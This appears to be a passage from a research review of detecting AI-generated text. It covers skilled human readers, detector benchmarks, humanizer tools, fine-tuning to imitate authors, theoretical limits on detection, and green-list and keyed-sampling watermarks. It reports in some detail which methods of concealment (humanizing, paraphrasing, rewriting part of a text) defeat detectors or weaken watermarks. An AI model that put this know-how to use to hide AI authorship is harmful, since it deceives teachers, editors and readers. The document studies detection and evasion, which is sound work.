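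Researchers disagree about who removed these words. Geng and Trotta attribute the decline to authors who learned of the words' bad reputation. The CHI study attributes it to the companies behind the models, arguing that newer models had stopped producing the famous words, since authors hiding AI use would have dropped the other marker words too. But authors may avoid only the words they have heard about, so this argument is not decisive. The timing on arXiv supports Geng and Trotta, since the decline began in April 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. The CHI papers appear once a year and cover several generations of models, so both causes could have contributed to the decline by 2026. If the companies caused most of it, the figures are weak evidence of how often authors conceal AI use. Either way, a reader using a 2024 word list will miss much of what AI writes in 2026.

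Some signs of AI writing persist after they are publicized. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 AI-favoured words and found that their combined share of the words in abstracts rose from 0.24% in 2015 to 0.55% in 2025. Cokyasar found AI-associated words 82% above their earlier trend in engineering abstracts, while comparable control words did not rise. The long dash is perhaps the most famous sign, yet dashes used as punctuation in CHI papers rose from 1.2 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.1 in 2026, the highest rate in 44 years. A single year's papers are weak evidence of a trend, however. These counts describe thousands of papers together and cannot show whether AI wrote a particular abstract.

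### What skilled readers still notice

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether people who know AI writing well can still recognize it when its signs are hidden. They took 150 English non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and had an AI model write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60, half of them human-written. They rated their confidence in each verdict and wrote a paragraph explaining it. The researchers never told them which verdicts were right.

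The five skilled readers had passed a demanding selection. In a pilot, four people who did not use LLMs for writing, including one who used chatbots every day for other purposes, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated. Their average confidence was four out of five. A fifth person, who edited AI text daily, was almost always right. The researchers then recruited ten more people who often edited AI text and had worked as writers or editors. Only four of them passed both a short test on hard articles and the full first batch, where the pass mark was 90%.

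The paper's title therefore overstates the finding. Six of ten people with the right background failed to qualify, so frequent use of ChatGPT for writing does not by itself make someone a reliable judge. The first batch's scores are also biased upward because the researchers used that batch to choose the readers, so the other four batches are a fairer test.

| AI articles written by | Detection rate, majority of five | Detection rate, average reader | Detection rate, weakest reader | False positive rate, average reader |
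|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 87% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 87% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 17% | 3% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 100% | 74% | 0% | 7% |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles and never labeled a human-written article as AI-generated. Because only 150 of the articles were human-written, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

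Paraphrasing had no visible effect on detection. For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence and borrowed the names of real people from the human versions. Readers mentioned vocabulary typical of AI in 88% of their explanations, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's unparaphrased articles. The rewording had evidently replaced some words typical of GPT-4o with others that are also typical of it.

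To make detection harder, the researchers also tested the five readers on humanized text. They paid the readers to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guide, and had OpenAI's o1-pro write articles that avoided those clues. The readers were less confident in this test, giving the lowest confidence rating to 15% of their verdicts, but four of them still flagged between 87% and 100% of the AI articles.

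The remaining reader had done well on the first three batches, then flagged only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 humanized ones. This reader had begun to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as proof of a human author, and o1-pro used them freely. Ordinary readers make the same mistake with contractions. Another of the five wrongly flagged 7 of 30 human articles in the humanized batch, up from 2 of 30 in the o1-pro batch. Concealment can therefore also harm honest authors, if it makes careful readers too suspicious.

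Voting helped because the readers relied on different clues. One noticed that the models kept inventing people called Emily or Sarah, while others checked whether quotations sounded like speech or whether details served a purpose. If five readers were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be wrong less than once in 100 articles. Russell's readers were individually right about 91% of the time, so one error in 300 articles is roughly what we would expect. Voting would not correct a mistaken belief that the readers shared.

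Humanizing removed telltale vocabulary more easily than deeper habits of composition. When readers judged correctly, 57% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary for ordinary o1-pro articles, compared with 42% for humanized ones. Readers still noticed predictable sentence patterns, a lack of surprise or humour, and quoted experts who all sounded like the article itself. Humanizing also added a small new sign of AI writing, the use of titles such as "Dr." more often than journalists use them. Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into categories, and a reader's stated reason may not be the real one, so the percentages are better evidence of which cues came to mind than of which cues readers relied on.

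Li and colleagues also found that edits that make an AI draft sound more human leave much of its organisation in place. Individual readers still lose accuracy, as Wang's annotators did when models avoided the differences the annotators had noticed. The loss was smaller in Russell's test, where the average reader's accuracy fell from 88% on plain o1-pro articles to 83% on humanized ones. Accuracy had already fallen several points with the switch to o1-pro, the newer model.

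A teacher reading an essay is in a weaker position than the five readers in Russell's study. The teacher reads alone, has not passed a selection test, and judges student prose instead of polished journalism. The study also used models that are now two years old and tested the researchers' own humanizer instead of a commercial one.

### Models tuned on one author

Fine-tuning may hide the signs of AI writing where rewriting fails to, because it changes how the model writes in the first place. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of creative writing programmes and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. In one version of the test, the models worked from instructions and examples, and in the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of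 30 authors. Readers compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

The table shows the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Readers | Prompted, closer in style | Prompted, better written | Tuned, closer in style | Tuned, better written |
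|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | about 29% | about 27% | 74% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated readers | about 51% | about 57% | 80% | 70% |

The trained writers preferred human prose to the prompted model's, but after the model was fine-tuned on the author's books, they preferred the model's. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the loss of AI habits such as clichés. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of those from the fine-tuned model.

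None of the readers had to say whether a passage was AI-generated, so the experiment does not show that they could not tell. They might have recognised AI text and still preferred it. A related study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), gives a hint that they did not recognise it. Trained writers in that study learned in interviews afterwards that they had preferred AI text, and many were deeply affected, which would be odd if they had already suspected it. Nobody has shown tuned passages to Russell's five readers, who were tested only on text that a model produced from a prompt.

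The results also come from short literary passages and authors with whole books to learn from, while a student usually has far less writing to tune a model on. The amount of text mattered little within the range that Chakrabarty and colleagues tried, but every author in it had published books. Tuning cost a median of $81 per author, including the generated text, so the price will not keep a determined user away. The researchers were aiming for good imitation, and the loss of cues was a side effect. By the definition above, tuning a model is concealment only when the user does it to hide AI's part in the work.

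### Editing by hand

Hand editing is probably the most common way to disguise AI text, but the evidence about it is the weakest. Geng and Trotta plausibly argue that people who are good at recognising AI writing should also be good at disguising it, but neither they nor Russell and colleagues tested this.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) comes closest to testing how concealment affects human readers. Twenty-one people with access to a chatbot wrote short opinion pieces about remote work. Twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions, and the other nine did not. Then 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons between a warned writer's piece and an unwarned writer's, each time picking the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time.

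Disguised AI use probably does not explain this result, because most writers in both groups had pasted in a chatbot's answer almost word for word. On Tabach's measure of overlap, where 1 means an exact copy of an AI reply, the median was 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the others. The groups were also similar in sentence length, pronouns and other features of style. Judges decided from a 150-word preview in about three quarters of the comparisons, so they had little chance to notice subtle editing.

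The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. Tabach's test treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they concern only 41 documents, as the paper acknowledges. The study assigned participants to groups by alternating participant numbers, not at random. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the figure falls to about 52%, which chance would produce roughly 7% of the time even if every comparison were independent.

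The warning may also have changed how people worked. On average, warned writers spent longer on the task and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, and several wrote a piece without it, which no unwarned writer did. With so few people, these differences too may be chance. Judges who took the pieces written without the chatbot for human writing were right, so those judgements don't show that concealment worked.

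## How concealment affects detectors, and whether detection must fail

Concealment can lower a detector's accuracy by a few percentage points or eliminate nearly all of it, depending on the method of concealment, the detector and the type of text. A well-known mathematical argument suggests that detection must become unreliable as models improve. The argument relies on an assumption about how AI writing will change, and the evidence for that assumption is mixed.

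### Imitating a particular author

In June 2026 Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on chatbot text written in someone else's style. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 well-known authors, all published before 2022. The authors were bloggers, fiction writers and scientists in equal numbers. Epoch AI then gave each author's five passages to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each model to write a new piece in the same style on a subject the model chose. For comparison, each model also wrote on the same subject from a plain prompt of a few words. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted texts.

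| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Fiction imitations missed | Blog imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 5% | 19% | 29% |

Detectors caught nearly all the text produced by plain prompting. When a model was given five sample passages to imitate, one in ten of its imitations got past the better detectors, rising to one in four for scientific writing. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 19 human passages as AI-generated. Most were fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages.

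Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this verdict as a miss. If it is counted as a detection instead, Pangram missed 6.1% of the imitations and GPTZero missed 8.8%. These lower figures may be more relevant in practice, since a teacher who sees "Mixed" would probably look at the essay again.

Pangram most often missed Gemini's imitations of scientists (16 of 33). With so few passages, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. OriginalityAI most often missed GPT-5.5's (13 of 33), so the test doesn't firmly establish which model evades detection best.

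AI-generated scientific prose is probably harder to detect because the conventions of scientific writing leave little room for personal style, so a model has less to imitate. Consistent with this, Al Ali and colleagues found human-written thesis abstracts far more predictable than human-written news. But AI-generated fiction can also evade detection. When Chakrabarty and colleagues tuned a model on an author's complete works instead of showing it a few passages, Pangram flagged only 3% of the model's literary prose.

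The imitation figures may not apply to students. The models were probably trained on these well-known authors' work, whereas a model imitating a student might have only the five old essays the student supplies. The test also covered only one kind of concealment, not rewriting tools or editing by hand.

### Polished abstracts and humanized ones

A student who hands in text worded by an AI may have written a draft first or written nothing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame measured how detectors treat each kind of text. They took 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three versions of each abstract by polishing it without the full article, polishing it with the full article, and writing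 a new abstract from the article.

Pangram and GPTZero scored every version, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag. The researchers then ran all the versions through a humanizer called Undetectable AI and scored them again.

| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| AI-polished, 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
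| AI-polished, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written by AI from the article, both periods | about 97% | about 85% |
| All AI versions after humanizing, 2013–2015 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| All AI versions after humanizing, 2023–2025 | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing with AI currently carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion does, but they warn in their appendix against reading this as a comparison of two error rates. Flags on polished abstracts are errors only if those abstracts count as human, while misses after humanizing are errors only if the same kind of text counts as AI. The comparison therefore makes sense only under a particular rule about AI use. If a college allows polishing and forbids ghostwriting, these detectors would often flag a student who followed the rule and almost never flag one who broke it and then used this humanizer. A college that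 forbids all AI would see the flags on polished abstracts as correct.

The polishing also went beyond a grammar check, because the prompt asked Gemini to make the abstract sound better and more human-like, and to change at least something. Karr and colleagues describe this as closer to light rewriting than to correction, so a student who only fixes commas probably runs a smaller risk than 64–80%. Pangram's commercial detector gives a four-way verdict that separates lightly assisted text from fully generated text. A single cut-off at 0.5 ignores that distinction, though a hurried teacher might too.

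Nobody knows how many of the 2023–2025 abstracts were written with AI, so the flags on those originals cannot be confirmed as false positives. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones. The researchers link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, which could make theology look more like AI writing. Greater use of AI in theology is the simpler explanation, because neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013–2015, when the field presumably used long words too.

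The two detectors' scores were fairly strongly correlated before humanizing (above 0.7) and hardly correlated afterwards (below 0.2). Each detector still flagged a few humanized texts, but mostly different ones. Using both would have helped little, because even with no overlap they would have caught about 7% of the humanized texts at most. The researchers also had a general model, GPT-5 Nano, judge the abstracts. It still flagged 70–80% of the humanized versions, but it had also flagged 47% of the originals from before ChatGPT, so its flags were very weak evidence of AI use.

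These figures come from published abstracts averaging 180 words, not from student essays. They also depend on one rewriting model, one humanizer at one setting, and one threshold.

### Why Pangram resisted one humanizer and missed another

Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed at most 5% of passages that StealthGPT had humanized. But Pangram missed more than 96% of the abstracts that Undetectable AI had humanized. Differences in the tools, texts and dates probably all contributed to the gap.

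The clearest evidence about the tools comes from *DAMAGE*, for which Masrour, Emi and Spero of the detection company Pangram Labs examined the output of 19 humanizers and paraphrasers by hand. They sorted the tools into three tiers by how fluent the output was and how well it kept the meaning, not by whether it fooled detectors. StealthGPT was in the top tier because its output closely matched the style of the original. Undetectable AI was in the bottom tier, with typos and prose at the level of an elementary school pupil. Other tools in that tier inserted invented citations or nonsense. When GPT-4o compared humanized passages with their originals, it rated the humanized version better 26% of the time for the top tier and 3% for the bottom one.

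The researchers then trained a detector on humanized text from only the top tier of tools, because including text from all the tools raised the false positive rate from about 3.4% to 6%. If Pangram trained its commercial versions the same way, their training data would have included text like StealthGPT's and little or nothing like Undetectable AI's. That would explain the gap well, but the company may have trained its later products differently.

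The texts also differed. Jabarian and Imas used mostly long passages, including novel excerpts and résumés of 800–1,000 words, which give a detector several times more text than an abstract does.

Results for any one tool also go out of date quickly. *Humanized but Still True?* analyses a public leaderboard of 11 commercial humanizers, tested in October 2026 on 33 AI-written essays, blog posts, emails and other texts. Seven commercial detectors scored the output. On average, they gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of all the tools. StealthGPT's output averaged 60% and WriteHuman's 96%. Undetectable AI had escaped detection almost completely in the Notre Dame test a few months earlier, though that test used other texts and a narrower set of detectors.

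Pangram has resisted StealthGPT for longer. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that in a collection of 7,706 texts, Pangram 4 caught 99.8% of AI texts before StealthGPT rewrote them and 94.2% afterwards. Across seven collections of humanized or otherwise disguised texts, its detection rate fell by an average of 4.9 percentage points. The largest drop was from 98.1% to 78.5%, on a set of 200 texts. EditLens-3B, a smaller detector, lost 42.6 points on average and caught none of those 200 texts after humanizing.

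### What retraining gains and costs

A detection company can respond to a new humanizer by training its detector on the humanizer's output. *DAMAGE* shows how much this helps and how much it harms honest writers. The researchers trained one version of their detector on ordinary human and AI text, and another with humanized text added, which made up less than 1% of the total. They humanized both human and AI essays and kept the original labels, so that the detector would learn to ignore the traces left by the humanizer. The test essays came from school pupils and university students, many of them learners of English.

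| Detector at its default threshold | Plain AI essays flagged | Humanized AI essays flagged | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram Labs' model without humanized training text | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| The same model with humanized training text | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

Most of the detector's apparent gain from retraining on humanized text came from flagging essays of all kinds more readily. The retrained version would wrongly flag about 340 of 10,000 human-written essays, more than twelve times the original's 27 or so. When the researchers set each version's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of human essays, the original caught 95.7% of humanized essays and the retrained version caught 98.3%. Lowering the original's threshold would therefore have achieved much the same result as retraining. The gain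 from retraining might be larger at the lower false positive rates that a school would need.

The team also tuned GPT-4o on rewrites that had slipped past its detector, to build a humanizer that could evade it. The detector still caught 93.2% of the essays this humanizer rewrote. The result is encouraging, but the company was testing its own product and tried only one round of attack. A determined outsider could try many more.

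Some researchers instead look for signs of AI in a text's content, since humanizers mostly change the phrasing and leave the ideas alone. For *Triospect* (2026), Bao, Rong and colleagues had a language model restate each text plainly, to keep the content and remove the style, and then ran an existing detector on both versions. Humanizing moved the scores of AI texts towards the human range, but it moved the scores of their restatements much less. Combining the measurements raised AUROC on humanized text by 22.3% over a strong existing method. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that an AI draft keeps much of its organisation after rewording.

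Examining a text's content does not guarantee that a detector will withstand disguise. *IdeaLens* presents a detector of the same name that looks for AI-generated ideas. The detector lost only 6.4 points on average when texts were disguised, but on texts rewritten by StealthGPT, its detection rate fell from 90.3% to 57.9%, a much larger drop than Pangram's.

Detectors also go out of date even when nobody is hiding anything. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared rewrites by 23 versions of language models. Detectors trained only on earlier versions worked on most new ones, but a detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught 0.2% of GPT-5.4's. Detectors failed most when a new version's vocabulary differed most from its predecessor's. An institution's own detector could therefore work through several releases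 and then fail suddenly. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular public audits.

### What humanizing does to the work

Evading detectors would be less useful if it required garbling the text badly. *Humanized but Still True?* found no reliable trade-off between evading detection and preserving a text's details among the 11 commercial humanizers. Tools that evaded detection better tended to keep fewer numbers, names and quotations, but the uncertainty range for the correlation included zero. HIX Bypass fooled the detectors fairly well and changed three of 56 numbers and none of 23 names. WriteHuman fooled them best and changed 13 numbers and eight names. Undetectable AI fooled them least, but still altered at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 55% of the documents that contained any.

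These counts miss some damage. One tool changed advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" to "take it easy the day before", and the checking program passed the change because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. The program also made the opposite mistake, wrongly reporting about one change in six.

### The argument that detection must fail

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well the best possible detector could do. Their argument has four steps, and the first three are mathematical.

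The first step treats human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts, so a given text can be more likely under one than the other. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. If 30% of AI texts and 10% of human texts contain a certain phrase, TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

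A detector with a fixed threshold flags a particular set of texts, so its detection rate minus its false positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. If TV is 0.5, no detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch more than 51% of AI texts.

The limit on AUROC follows by geometry. On a graph of detection rate against false positive rate, the best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The only part of the square above the curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, whose area is (1 − TV)²/2. The area below is therefore 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the published formula:

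AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The requirements are demanding. To catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, TV has to be at least 0.89.

Step four is the assumption that TV shrinks as language models get better at imitating human text. If it keeps shrinking, the highest possible AUROC falls towards 0.5, the score for random guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption the core of their argument but acknowledge that it is very hard to check, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts.

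They offered two experiments in support. In one, they invented a miniature language whose texts were three tokens long and trained small neural networks to imitate it; larger networks came closer to the original. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the counting manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each token's group. The estimated distance between the web text and the model's output fell as the model grew.

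Both experiments are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Replacing each word with one of five labels discards nearly everything a reader or detector would use, and discarding information can make two distributions look closer but never further apart. The true distance could have stayed large or changed differently from the measured one. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue web text, so a bigger version naturally continued it more faithfully, whereas chatbots are trained for a different purpose.

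The same paper also reports practical attacks. After machine paraphrasing, the AUROC of statistical detectors fell from 0.965 to 0.252, and a RoBERTa detector's detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 100% to 60%. The researchers used a larger paraphrasing tool against other kinds of detector, and human raters judged that about 70% of its paraphrases preserved the content well. These results show that particular detectors from 2023 were fragile, but not that every detector must be.

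The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV, which is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. A good result from a detector therefore proves that the two distributions were far apart for the texts in that test. In Desai and colleagues' test, Pangram detected 97% of the AI texts with no false flags, so TV was about 0.97 or more. Epoch AI's figures imply a TV of roughly 0.9 or more for the imitations as a whole and roughly 0.75 or more for the scientific ones. Misses don't prove that the distributions were close, because a better detector might have caught the same texts. For plainly prompted text in 2026, the theorem's limit on detection is therefore too high to matter.

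### The reply that more text restores detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but think the conclusion is too pessimistic because it concerns a single sample. Small differences add up when an examiner has many samples from the same source.

Suppose 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human sentences have some harmless feature. The distance for a single sentence is 0.1, and a verdict based on one sentence is right only 55% of the time. Now suppose all the sentences come from one source and are independent, and the examiner says "AI" if more than half have the feature.

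| Sentences examined | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | about 69% |
| 101 | about 84% |
| 401 | about 98% |

Chakraborty and colleagues proved a general version. As the number of samples grows, the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast, and the limit on AUROC rises with it. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV² × ln(1/(1 − A)), where A is the AUROC that the examiner wants. For a target of 0.9, this expression comes to about 230 when TV is 0.1 and about 920 when TV is 0.05. These are not exact counts, because the theorem leaves a constant factor open, but halving the distance quadruples the text required. Enough text makes detection possible unless the two distributions are exactly the same, which the researchers think is unlikely because people write in such varied ways.

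In their experiments, detectors also did better with more text. A simple classifier that judged texts in pairs from the same source reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for single texts. Ready-made detectors improved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as passages grew longer. Paraphrasing cut performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

Another of their results is less persuasive. They estimated that the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 when they compared single words to 0.97 when they compared six-word sequences. But almost no six-word sequence occurs twice in a few hundred passages, so even two sets of human writing would look nearly distinct by this method. All these tests used models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, which are now at least three years old.

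The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the original argument leaves out the length of a text and the number of texts an examiner can collect. Whether these help depends on the situation. An investigator studying a social media account, which is Chakraborty's example, can gather hundreds of posts, while a teacher has one essay of perhaps 25 sentences. Those sentences are also dependent because they share a topic and an argument, and the researchers' extended theorem shows that detection requires more text when samples are dependent.

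Collecting a student's essays over a term helps a detector only if the student wrote all of them or AI wrote all of them. If the student wrote four and a chatbot wrote the fifth, the essays taken together would look mostly human. The same is true of a single essay if AI wrote two of its ten paragraphs.

The reply to the claim that detection must fail works best for large collections of text. Geng and Trotta could see AI's influence in word counts across more than a million abstracts, although one use of "delve" could not show that AI had influenced a particular abstract. A journal could estimate how much AI writing it receives in a year far more confidently than it could judge whether any one manuscript was AI-written.

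Together, the two theorems imply that detection can succeed or fail, depending on the text's length and its distance from human writing. A user who brings a text of a given length close enough to human writing will evade every detector, but if the distance stays the same, a long enough text will be detectable. Since the assignment sets an essay's length, the outcome depends on the distance.

### Whether AI writing is approaching human writing

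Models have become far more capable since 2023, but their ordinary writing has not become hard to detect. The best explanation is that companies train chatbots to be helpful, not simply to write as people do. A base model has learned only to continue text from a large collection, most of it written by people. Companies then train it further on instructions and preferred answers, which is called instruction tuning. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram often judged text from base models to be overwhelmingly human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

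This finding supports part of Sadasivan's assumption, since base models, which only imitate human text, do come close enough to it to fool good detectors. But the chatbots that most people use have since learned a recognisable style, and making them more capable won't necessarily remove it. The finding also means that detectors largely recognise the habits of these chatbots, so text without those habits is much more likely to pass. Pangram Labs left base models out of the training data for its 2025 detector because people rarely use them and their prose is worse.

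Measures of predictability can mislead on whether detection must fail. A detector that treats predictability as a sign of AI writing scored the unpredictable gpt-oss-20B texts in Tang and colleagues' test as more human than human writing. Its AUROC of 0.03 on those texts means its scores separate the two kinds of writing as cleanly as an AUROC of 0.97 would, but with the labels reversed.

*Humanized but Still True?* tested detectors on official American texts from 2026 and AI rewrites of them. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, meaning that the rewrites tended to look more human than the originals. Running the rewrites through an open humanizer made them easier for both detectors to catch. The paper also tested Jev, a general model that chooses between stated options, by asking it who had produced each text. Jev distinguished human originals from humanized versions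 with an AUROC of 0.864, but at a threshold of 0.5 it called 24% of the human originals AI, too many for its results to justify accusing anyone.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is closing. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), language models of several generations judged whether AI had written a text. Most of the newest models, which were the best judges overall, missed 13.4% of texts by their own generation, more than they missed of older AI texts. The oldest models missed more than 80% of AI text from every generation, so the choice of detector mattered much more than the age of the model that wrote the text.

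The gap between AI and human writing shrinks most when someone tries to close it. Pangram caught all 297 of Epoch AI's plainly prompted texts, 90% of the imitations, and 3% of the passages from Chakrabarty's tuned models. Those passages were shorter than Epoch AI's and came from a different model, so the 3% is not strictly comparable with the other two figures. The results still suggest that detection now depends more on how a user obtained a text than on how advanced the model is.

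## Watermarks and signed records of origin

Style-based detection works only while AI writing differs from human writing, but a provider can mark its output so that it can be recognised. Any reader can notice a stylistic cue such as "delve" and any user can delete it, whereas detecting a mark requires a secret key or a digital signature. The provider usually adds the mark, although conference organisers have also hidden phrases in papers to catch reviewers who paste the papers into a chatbot.

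Sadasivan and colleagues' argument that detection must fail as AI writing approaches human writing also applies only partly to watermarks. The provider shifts its output towards a pattern that no human writer knows, and anyone with the key can measure that shift even in text that reads exactly like a person's.

### The green-list method

Early text watermarks used a "green list", a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 article on the French AI company's own watermark, summarises the idea. The steps are these:

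1. Before the model writes a token, the software combines a secret key with the token or tokens just before it and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator sorts the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list takes a fixed share, γ (gamma), such as one half.
3. The software raises the model's score for every green token, then draws the next token as usual.
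4. The software makes new lists for the token after that.

A model completing "the ship sailed into the" might give "harbour" a 40% chance and "port" 30%. Suppose "port" is green, "harbour" is red, and the remaining 30% is split equally between the two lists. If the software doubles the weight of every green token, the chance of "port" rises to 41% and that of "harbour" falls to 28%. A few sentences later, "harbour" may be green and "port" red, so a reader sees no steady preference for either word. Over a whole text, however, green tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

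Anyone with the key can test for this surplus, without the model or the user's prompt. The detector rebuilds the lists from the text, counts the green tokens (G) among all the tokens (N), and computes

z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

In text written without the key, each token is green only by chance, with probability γ. The expected number of green tokens is then γN, and the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number, is √(γ(1 − γ)N). So z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds γN.

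With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.07, or 4.24. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

Now suppose the user rewrites half of the text. The 100 original tokens that remain still include about 65 green ones, but the 100 new ones include only about 50, as any human text would. The total is 115 and z falls to 2.12, a score that about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach. A detector set to a 1% false positive rate flags scores above 2.33, so it would miss this text.

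That calculation assumes that the user rewrote one continuous half of the text. Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because each list depends on the preceding token, so replacing one token also gives the detector the wrong list for the next. The table shows several cases for a scheme that uses only one preceding token.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
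|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 200 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| One continuous half rewritten | 200 | 115 | 2.12 | 1 in 60 |
| Every second token replaced | 200 | 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Untouched, half as long | 100 | 65 | 3.00 | 1 in 740 |
| Untouched, twice as long | 400 | 260 | 6.00 | 1 in a billion |

Some text has no room for a watermark because the next token is almost certain. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a request for Shakespeare's most famous saying. The best answer is "To be, or not to be", and any change would spoil it.

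A watermark's clearest advantage over an ordinary detector is that its false positive rate follows from a formula instead of varying with genre and writer. A small vocabulary or a formal style does not make a writer's words match a secret key, so the test should treat a learner of English and a novelist alike. However, the formula treats tokens as independent, so a detector has to count a repeated phrase only once or the repetition will inflate z. A human text that quotes a chatbot at length may also be flagged, because it does contain marked tokens.

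### Keyed sampling

The green list changes the model's word probabilities, making "port" more likely than "harbour" in the example. Newer schemes keep the probabilities unchanged and change only the source of the random numbers. Mistral compares this to replacing coin tosses with a computed sequence of heads and tails. The sequence looks random, but anyone who has the secret number used to compute it can reproduce it. A real coin would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 of its results in a row.

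Mistral's watermark uses a method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each candidate token, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding tokens. It then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave that token. Here is one draw, with invented values of r:

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
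| port | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| soup | 0.001 | 0.95 | almost 0 |

"Port" wins this draw. The values of r are different after other words, and over many such draws "harbour" still wins 40% of the time and "port" 30%, as they would without a watermark. The detector needs only the r of each word in the text. Words chosen this way tend to have a high r, as "port" does here, while words chosen by a person have an average r of 0.5.

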